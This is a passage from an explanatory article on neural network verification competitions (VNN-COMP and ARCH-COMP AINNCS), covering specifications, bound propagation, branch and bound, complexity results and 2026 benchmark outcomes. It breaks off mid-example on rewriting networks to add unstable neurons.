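# What Neural Network Verification Competitions Show About Scaling Formal Safety Guarantees

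## What do verification competitions test?

Neural network verification uses software to prove that a neural network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated range. Two yearly competitions test such software. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run since 2020 and covers networks on their own. The other is the Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) category of ARCH-COMP, a competition attached to a workshop on verifying physical systems. The category has run since 2019 and covers networks that control something, such as a car, a drone or a pendulum.

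Advocates of provable safety for advanced AI, including supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", propose that developers prove a system meets a safety specification before anyone relies on it. The yearly competition results show what programs can prove about neural networks, on which networks, and in how much time.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

A feedforward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In most of the networks relevant here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a layer computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, and b the list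 of constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy network that can be checked by hand. It has one input x and two hidden units (neurons). One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. Suppose the claim is that the output always equals the input. Testing a thousand values of x without finding an error would not prove the claim for any other value. The proof needs two cases. If x is zero or more, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the output is 0 − (−x), which is x. These cases cover every number, so the claim holds for all inputs.

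A specification makes such a claim precise by defining a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It holds if every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the acceptable outputs might be those in which the correct label keeps the highest score. Researchers check this property, called local robustness, most often.

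*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that testing cannot cover every input, because the set of inputs is effectively infinite. A network that does well on a large sample may still fail elsewhere. Testers can improve on random sampling with an adversarial attack, a search that repeatedly adjusts an input to push the network towards a mistake, but a failed attack does not show that the property holds. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, stable answers at most others, so that attacks would miss the errors. The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples planted this way.

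A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return three results:

- **Verified**: the program has proved the specification for all allowed inputs.
- **Falsified**: it has found a counterexample, meaning an allowed input with an unacceptable output. Anyone can check one by running the network once.
- **Unknown**: it has done neither, perhaps because time ran out.

Competition tables often print UNSAT for verified and SAT for falsified because the tools check whether a counterexample exists.

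A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a correct answer given enough time. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so the hard part is staying sound while still proving something. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. If every output in this set is acceptable, the property is proved. If some are not, the property may still hold, and the verifier has to do a more precise analysis or return "unknown".

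### A network on its own

Open-loop verification proves a property of a network's output for a set of inputs, with no surrounding system. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

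Earlier certification work had tested the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to rule out faults in its neural networks, so they wrote ten specifications to prove. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, which would make it the network's advice. Their verifier, Reluplex, proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours in total.

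Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which requires that a network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It found a counterexample to property 8, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Thirty-five networks violated property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged this behavior acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. So a counterexample can expose a badly chosen specification as well as a bad network.

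The proof of property 3 is valid, but it establishes only a modest claim. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart horizontally. The property excludes only the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network that advised a turn in the wrong direction would still satisfy it. The property also doesn't cover what the aircraft does after the advisory.

### A network in a loop

Closed-loop verification proves a property of a physical system over time while a network controls it. Equations of motion describe the physical system, which is called the plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with two cars. The car in front suddenly brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of the car behind. The question is whether the rear car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

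The system works in control steps of 0.1 seconds, so five seconds takes 50 steps. At each step the network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command, which holds until the next step. The equations of motion determine where both cars are 0.1 seconds later, and that new state goes back into the network.

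In the specification, the front car starts at position 90 to 110 with a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the rear car starts at 10 to 11 with a speed of 30 to 30.2. (The benchmark doesn't give units of length, but metres fit the numbers.) The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed, or about 52 at the start, when the gap is between 79 and 100. A verifier has to compute a set that contains every state the two cars can reach from these starting ranges, and show that the gap is at least the safe distance throughout that set.

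All four tools in the 2026 edition proved it in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, solved a slightly different problem, in which the network adjusts the acceleration continuously instead of once every 0.1 seconds.

This property is closer to what most people mean by "safe" than property 3, because it concerns the distance between cars rather than the scores inside a controller. It still depends on the equations describing the cars reasonably well, and it covers only five seconds.

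### The rules of VNN-COMP

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, had no winner and that teams used their own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the results. Since 2021 the organizers have run the tools themselves, on rented Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost. The VNN-COMP website lists an edition for every year up to 2026.

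*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The basic task, called an instance, consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a group of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours, such as six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each, though two of the 2026 benchmarks have listed totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, as 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

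A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and zero for no answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, up from 100 in 2021 and 2022, so one error cancels out fifteen correct answers. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that adding up benchmarks also favors tools that can handle every kind of network in the competition over tools that handle a few kinds very well.

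For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, but this rule leaves room for dispute when numbers fall very close to the boundary. A verifier can also enter without proving that it is sound. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, searches for violations by sampling and optimization and can return "verified" when it finds none. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

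Since 2024 there have been two tracks, and participants vote on which benchmarks go in each. A benchmark that at least half of them choose enters the regular track. Any other benchmark with at least one vote enters the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 instances.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, won both tracks. In the official tally, it "verified" 3,164 instances in the regular track. Of these, 1,982 were proofs, which is the relevant figure for judging how much the tools can prove, and 1,182 were counterexamples.

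### The rules of ARCH-COMP AINNCS

The closed-loop competition is smaller and has no scores. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report (2019)* covers the first edition, in which three tools tried five benchmarks. It does not rank the tools, because the problems were so diverse and the category was new. The organizers have kept to that policy, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as surveying existing solutions. Their 2026 edition had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Some specifications require the system to avoid a dangerous region, and others require it to reach a goal region in time. For each tool, the organizers publish a table that gives the result ("verified", "falsified" or "unknown") and running time for every instance the team attempted.

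Since 2023 all the tools have run on the same server, which makes the running times easier to compare. But teams still tune their parameters for each benchmark, such as how precisely to approximate the equations of motion or how many pieces to cut the set of starting states into. One of the 2026 benchmarks is a double pendulum with two controllers. For the less robust controller, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same specification in 67 seconds after its developers had cut the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in about 14 minutes with 72 pieces. The specification was true, so the results differed because of the tools' methods and settings.

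VNN-COMP has also allowed teams to tune their tools for each benchmark. A "verified" result in either competition therefore usually means that experts who knew the benchmark in advance proved the property with their own tool. An engineer who runs a tool with default settings on a new network should expect somewhat worse results, though neither competition measures how much worse.

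## How does a program prove something about a neural network?

Checking every on/off combination of the neurons, as in the toy network with two hidden units, works in principle for any ReLU network, but the number of cases can grow too fast for this to be practical. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides the alternatives into two families. Constraint-based methods write the network and the specification as a system of equations and inequalities and solve it, which leads to complete verifiers. Abstraction-based methods compute an over-approximation of the outputs. The best current tools combine the two, starting with a fast approximation and splitting into cases only where it is too coarse.

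An example small enough for pencil and paper shows most of the machinery. Two inputs, x1 and x2, can each take any value from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden neurons, A and B, whose inputs are a and b:

a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The claim is that y is at most 2.5. It is true because the largest possible value of y is 2, reached for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. A verifier isn't given this maximum, and the methods below differ in how close they get to it and how much computation they need.

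### Interval bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from limits on the layer before. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron. Here a and b both lie between −2 and 2. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the new limits, 0 and 2. Adding the two outputs puts y between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the result is "unknown".

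The bound of 4 is sound, but no input comes near it. ReLU(a) equals 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and ReLU(b) equals 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so they can't both equal 2 for the same input. The intervals miss this because they don't record that both neurons depend on the same x2. The overestimate grows in a deep network because each layer starts from the previous layer's inflated intervals.

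### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that preserves some of that shared dependence by bounding the output with a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number. The bend in the ReLU makes this difficult. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) is z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) is 0. Neither case needs approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. CROWN then replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

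The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u

The gap between this line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where the line has height −ul/(u − l) and the ReLU is zero. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for each ReLU gives

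y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms have cancelled, and the bound has dropped from 4 to 3. That is still not enough to prove the claim.

For a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get an upper bound, the program substitutes the upper line for each unstable neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each one with a negative weight. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer's values, and the program repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It then maximizes the resulting linear function over the input box by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger value. The lines depend on l and u for every hidden neuron, so the program first computes those bounds in the same way, treating each neuron as the output of a shorter network.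 Zhang and colleagues report that the method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using different formulas for the lines.

The choice of α affects lower bounds on y, which matter when a later layer gives y a negative weight. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, required the two lines to be parallel. In the example that means α = 1/2, which gives y ≥ x1 and so a lower bound of −1. Setting α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact, and α = 1 gives −2. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, which let Zhang and colleagues certify robustness to perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

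### Branch and bound

To get below 3, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. In branch and bound, it picks an unstable neuron, considers "on" and "off" separately, and computes a new bound for each. Here it starts with neuron A.

- **A is off (a < 0).** ReLU(a) is exactly 0, so y ≤ b/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This is below 2.5, so the case is closed.
- **A is on (a ≥ 0).** ReLU(a) is exactly a, so y ≤ a + b/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1.

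The claim has to hold in both cases, so the overall bound is the worse of the two bounds, which is still 3. Splitting A removed the error in A, but the upper line for B is one unit too high at x1 = x2 = 1. That point satisfies a ≥ 0, so the split doesn't exclude it.

The verifier therefore splits B as well, but only in the case that is still open. If B is on, y = a + b = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If B is off, y = a, which is also at most 2. The bound is now 2, the true maximum, so the claim is proved. The proof took three cases rather than four because the case with A off did not need a second split.

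A real verifier does the same with a long list of open cases. It closes those whose bounds satisfy the specification, splits the rest, and looks for counterexamples along the way. If the claim had been that y is at most 1.9, splitting could never have closed every case, but running the network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would have given y = 2 and disproved the claim.

Some verifiers split the ranges of the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting x2 at zero gives narrower intervals for both a and b, and the linear bound falls to 8/3, or about 2.67, in each half. For this network, one input split helps more than one neuron split. But halving every input once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² for a small color photograph with 3,072 inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU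 networks, according to its developers in Ladner and colleagues.

### How many cases can there be?

Each unstable neuron has two states, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations. That is about a thousand for 10 neurons, 10¹⁵ for 50, and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Within any one combination the network is linear and a standard linear programming solver can check it quickly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of combinations.

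Many combinations can never occur. In a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 10¹⁵ combinations are possible. More inputs and more layers allow many more regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit that grows like the width of a layer raised to a power, where the exponent is the number of hidden layers multiplied by the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, that is 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹.

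A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the explosion for every network. Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and here it can do so by running the network on the proposed counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the P ≠ NP conjecture).

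The argument translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete puzzle, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's three alternatives, with 0 for false and 1 for true, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these values for all the clauses gives a network whose output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

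Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof that the problem is NP-complete. Network inputs can be any real number, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also accepts everything in between. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired a separate gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, so the original conclusion still holds. Finally, they proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

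Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum output to within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. They also show that limiting networks to few inputs does not remove the worst-case difficulty. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, a program can list all the regions in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both numbers. Under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no algorithm can do essentially better than this brute-force listing on every network.

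All of these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every complete verifier has some networks and specifications on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial. The networks in the proof were built to encode logic problems rather than trained on data, so the theorems don't imply that a network trained to steer aircraft is among the hard cases.

The Reluplex experiments show how wide the gap can be. Reluplex delays splitting by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistency when it can, and splits the neuron only after five repairs. To prove property 3, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, it needed 52,080 splits for 42 networks, an average of 1,240 each. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons determined the state of all the others.

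NP-completeness is therefore a poor reason to dismiss verification, but the good results on ACAS Xu don't show that verification works in general. Reluplex still ran out of time on property 7, which concerns a single network of the same size with a larger set of allowed inputs. In practice, the difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable over the allowed inputs and how many of those the verifier has to split, and neither number can be determined from the size of the network.

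### What α,β-CROWN adds

The verifier that won both tracks of VNN-COMP in 2026 is named after two sets of adjustable numbers. One set, the α values, contains the slopes of the lower lines. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and still be sound. Adjusting the slopes can also tighten the limits l and u of the hidden neurons, which greatly improves the upper lines. For example, narrowing an interval from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] halves the largest gap, from 1 to 0.5. Verifiers based on linear programming usually compute those limits only once, so this method can produce better bounds even though it takes less computation.

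The β values deal with a weakness of bound propagation inside branch and bound. After a split, plain CROWN replaces the ReLU with the correct straight line, but it still takes the maximum over all the original inputs, including those that the split has ruled out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, use the pair x + y and x − y to illustrate the problem, and the example above can show the remedy. Suppose both neurons are off and a later layer needs an upper bound on x1. Over the whole square, the bound is 1. But a and b are both negative in this case, so subtracting positive multiples of them from x1 can only make it larger:

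x1 ≤ x1 − β₁a − β₂b

With both β values at ½, the right-hand side is x1 − x1 = 0, so the bound drops from 1 to 0. Any nonnegative β values give a valid bound, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to search for good ones. The same technique detects contradictory cases, such as one in which x1 + x2 is negative and x1 + x2 − 1 is positive. In such a case the bound keeps improving without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues had to call a linear programming solver to find these contradictions.

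Cutting planes reduce the need to split. The two upper lines in the example bound A and B separately, and together they allow y to reach x1 + 2. Checking the four on/off combinations shows that y never exceeds x1 + 1. Adding this inequality lowers the bound to 2 without any splits. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it cuts away part of the over-approximation, while still holding for everything the network can do. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes GCP-CROWN, which takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer programming solver (a general-purpose optimizer for problems with yes/no variables, here the on/off states) and adds them to bound propagation. The solver isn't designed for neural networks, so better cuts may well exist.

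Graphics processors (GPUs) supply the speed. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, much like running the network, so a GPU can bound large batches of cases at the same time. Linear programming solvers are hard to parallelize in this way. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour each:

| Bounding method | Rule for choosing neurons | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
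|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Optimized α, no β | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The linear programming verifier processed one case every 2.3 seconds, while the fastest version of β-CROWN processed about 1,760 per second. Some of that difference may come from hardware, since the figures for the older tools come from their developers. The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they choose which neuron to split next. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. FSB computes the bounds for the most promising candidates before choosing, which cut the number of cases by more than half.

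Splitting can help far more than these averages suggest. On one classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, in an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could have exceeded 76.5%. A rival method, which uses a tighter relaxation called semidefinite programming, proved robustness for 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

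According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN also includes BICCOS, which provides a second source of cutting planes, and GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, it can also compute tight limits for each neuron and then pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Other tools carry a geometric shape forwards through the network instead of working backwards from the output. A zonotope is a center point plus fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. In the example, the possible pairs (a, b) are x1 times (1, 1) plus x2 times (1, −1). These pairs form a diamond, which a zonotope represents exactly. The intervals allow a square with twice the diamond's area.

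The approximation starts at the ReLU, where a standard zonotope method encloses an unstable neuron's output between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. For neuron A, the lines are a/2 and a/2 + 1. The resulting range for y is −1 to 3. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, and the lower limit is as loose as Fast-Lin's.

The extra variables also increase the computation needed to pass the shape from layer to layer. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, conclude that linear bounds are typically more precise than zonotopes for a similar amount of computation, and that intervals take much less computation than either but lose too much precision. However, a zonotope describes all the outputs jointly, which is useful when they feed into a further calculation,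 as in a control loop. CORA and PyRAT both rely on zonotopes, and like α,β-CROWN, they also use splitting and GPUs.

A star set also has a center and directions, but its variables only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so it can represent more shapes than a zonotope. Cutting the diamond along the line a = 0 leaves two triangles, which are star sets but not zonotopes. A verifier can therefore pass a star set through a ReLU exactly by cutting it in two wherever a neuron is unstable. In the example, this produces four pieces and the true maximum of 2. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, as the number of cases does in branch and bound.

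The verifier can also keep a single star set and add three inequalities for each unstable neuron: its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. This gives a range of 0 to 3. Computing limits from a star set usually requires solving linear programs, a computation that CROWN was designed to avoid.

Two VNN-COMP entrants, nnenum and NNV, are built on star sets. NNV starts with a coarse approximation, then tries finer ones and finally, where feasible, the exact method, stopping when it has an answer or runs out of time. If a property is false, the exact method lets NNV construct the complete set of inputs that violate it, not just a single counterexample.

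## How large a network can be verified on its own?

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters (weights and constants), and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that network's benchmark. The same tool proved only 123 of the 200 properties for two other networks with about 70,000 parameters each, and left 77 undecided.

So the limit on what can be verified can't usefully be stated as a number of parameters. The specification matters at least as much as the network, and a network's size mostly doesn't reflect the features that make it hard to verify.

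### The 2026 results

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 instances. In the official tally for the extended track, it settled all 245, with 91 proofs and 154 counterexamples.

The 94% figure depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. The safeNLP benchmark, which tests small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, supplies 1,080 of the instances and 662 of the 1,182 counterexamples. Of the 209 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle correctly, 205 come from seven benchmarks in which every pixel of an image can vary.

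The table shows 12 of the 30 benchmarks, in descending order of their largest network, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. The third column gives the effective input dimension, which is the number of input values the specification lets vary. The results are for the tool that settled the most instances, with one exception explained below.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Falsified | Settled |
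|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138M | 1 to at least 95,000 | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500k–68M | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 of 21 |
| TLL (two-level lattice networks) | 17k–67M | 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys (database and video systems) | 33k–37M | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 194 of 194 |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera images) | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
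| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6M | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| Traffic signs (binarized networks) | 0.9M–1.8M | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Vision transformers | 68k–76k | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13k | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4k | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 80 of 80 |

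The TinyImageNet result comes from Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second overall and settled one more TinyImageNet instance than α,β-CROWN. The vision transformer row is an exception. It gives α,β-CROWN's result, although a tool called ACT reported all 200 of those properties as proved. No other tool came close to that number.

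A tool can settle an instance by proving the property or by disproving it, and these are very different achievements. Disproving a property takes only one bad input and one run of the network, so it is feasible even for very large inputs. The extended track includes an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million varying inputs. Four tools settled all six of its instances, but only by finding counterexamples, so the results don't show that any tool could prove a property at that scale.

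A verifier may also leave an instance undecided only because it ran out of time. The limit was 100 seconds for each vision transformer and CIFAR-100 instance, on one rented machine with one GPU. A company certifying a product could run a verifier for days on a single property, but even that may not be enough if the number of cases multiplies with every split.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

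A network's parameter count roughly determines how much arithmetic it takes to run the network once. A single pass of bound propagation takes a modest multiple of that, and GPUs do it well. Verification is hard when the verifier has to consider many cases after the first pass, and a small network can require far more cases than a huge one.

The TLL networks, which combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums, are an extreme example. The largest has 67 million parameters, but most of its weights are zero, and it combines only 64 linear functions of two variables. The specifications are easy too, since each only requires the output to stay above or below a randomly chosen number, which is often far from any value the network produces. SobolBox, the entrant that relies on sampling and cannot give sound proofs, also got all 32 answers right.

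At the other end of the table, the LSNC-ReLU network has 275 parameters, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it. The task is to show that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The specifications cover ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states, and some tools may have failed because they don't support such specifications well. α,β-CROWN has a technique suited to this problem, which discards parts of the input region that cannot contain a violation. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this cut the running time for similar stability proofs by more than half.

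Even the parameter counts are unreliable. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists four times as many parameters for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks as the 2026 report does. One of the two reports probably counted bytes instead, since a parameter stored as a 32-bit number takes up four bytes.

Size does matter in one way, because a tool has to be able to load the network and push bounds through it. Only four of the 13 entrants settled any VGGNet-16 instance, even with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

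### How many inputs vary, and by how much

A short calculation shows why the specification has so much influence. Take a neuron in the first layer with weights w₁ to wₙ, and let z₀ be its input (before the ReLU) for the original photograph. If each of the n pixel values can change by up to ε, the neuron's input can be anything between

z₀ − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) and z₀ + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The neuron is unstable if this range includes values on both sides of zero. Suppose that every weight has size 0.02, that z₀ is 0.1, and that ε is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. If all 3,072 values of a small color photograph can vary, the range extends 0.24 on either side of z₀, so the neuron is unstable. If only five can vary, the range extends 0.0004 and the neuron is always on. It would also stay on if all 3,072 values varied by a tenth as much. Later layers start from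 these ranges, so allowing more variation in the input usually makes more neurons unstable throughout the network.

The MetaRoom benchmark shows that large networks can be verified when the input changes are small enough. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and all 5,376 input values can vary, more than in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Yet three tools settled 99 of the 100 instances. The specifications describe how an image changes when a camera moves or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 degrees. The proofs are valid, but they cover far less movement than a robot's camera undergoes when it shakes.

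The VGGNet-16 result needs the same scrutiny. This well-known image classifier takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Müller and colleagues report that the specifications range from changing a single pixel to changing more than 95,000 of these numbers. The 2022 benchmark never varied the whole image, because doing so caused a problem with the program that reads specification files. The 2026 report gives the upper end of the range as all 150,528 numbers, although the benchmark still has its 2022 name.

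Neither report lists how many values vary in each of the 18 instances, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18, from the single-pixel perturbations to the widest. The reports also omit the size of the changes, which matters more because without it readers can't tell whether the proofs cover visible changes to a photograph or only minute ones.

The single-pixel cases are much easier to verify than the size of the network suggests. VGGNet-16 has about 13.6 million neurons, 3.2 million of them in the first layer. Each first-layer neuron takes a three-by-three pixel window as input, and each window position has 64 neurons, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of them. The affected area grows with each layer, but much of the network has fixed values that need no approximation.

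Some researchers reduce the number of varying inputs by describing images with a few meaningful quantities. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Other researchers had already put an image generator in front of this controller, so the combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. The cGAN benchmark uses the same approach for images of a vehicle ahead, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. Some of these networks include vision transformers. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances.

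This approach makes the specification easier to check and more meaningful, because "up to two meters from the center line" describes a real situation better than "up to 1/255 per pixel". However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It does not apply if glare or a dirty lens causes a real camera to produce a different image for the same position.

### Unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons depends on the weights as well as the specification. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, creates harder benchmarks by rewriting a network so that it has more unstable neurons but still computes exactly the same function.

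A simple identity shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and passes z through unchanged. The following expression also equals z:

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

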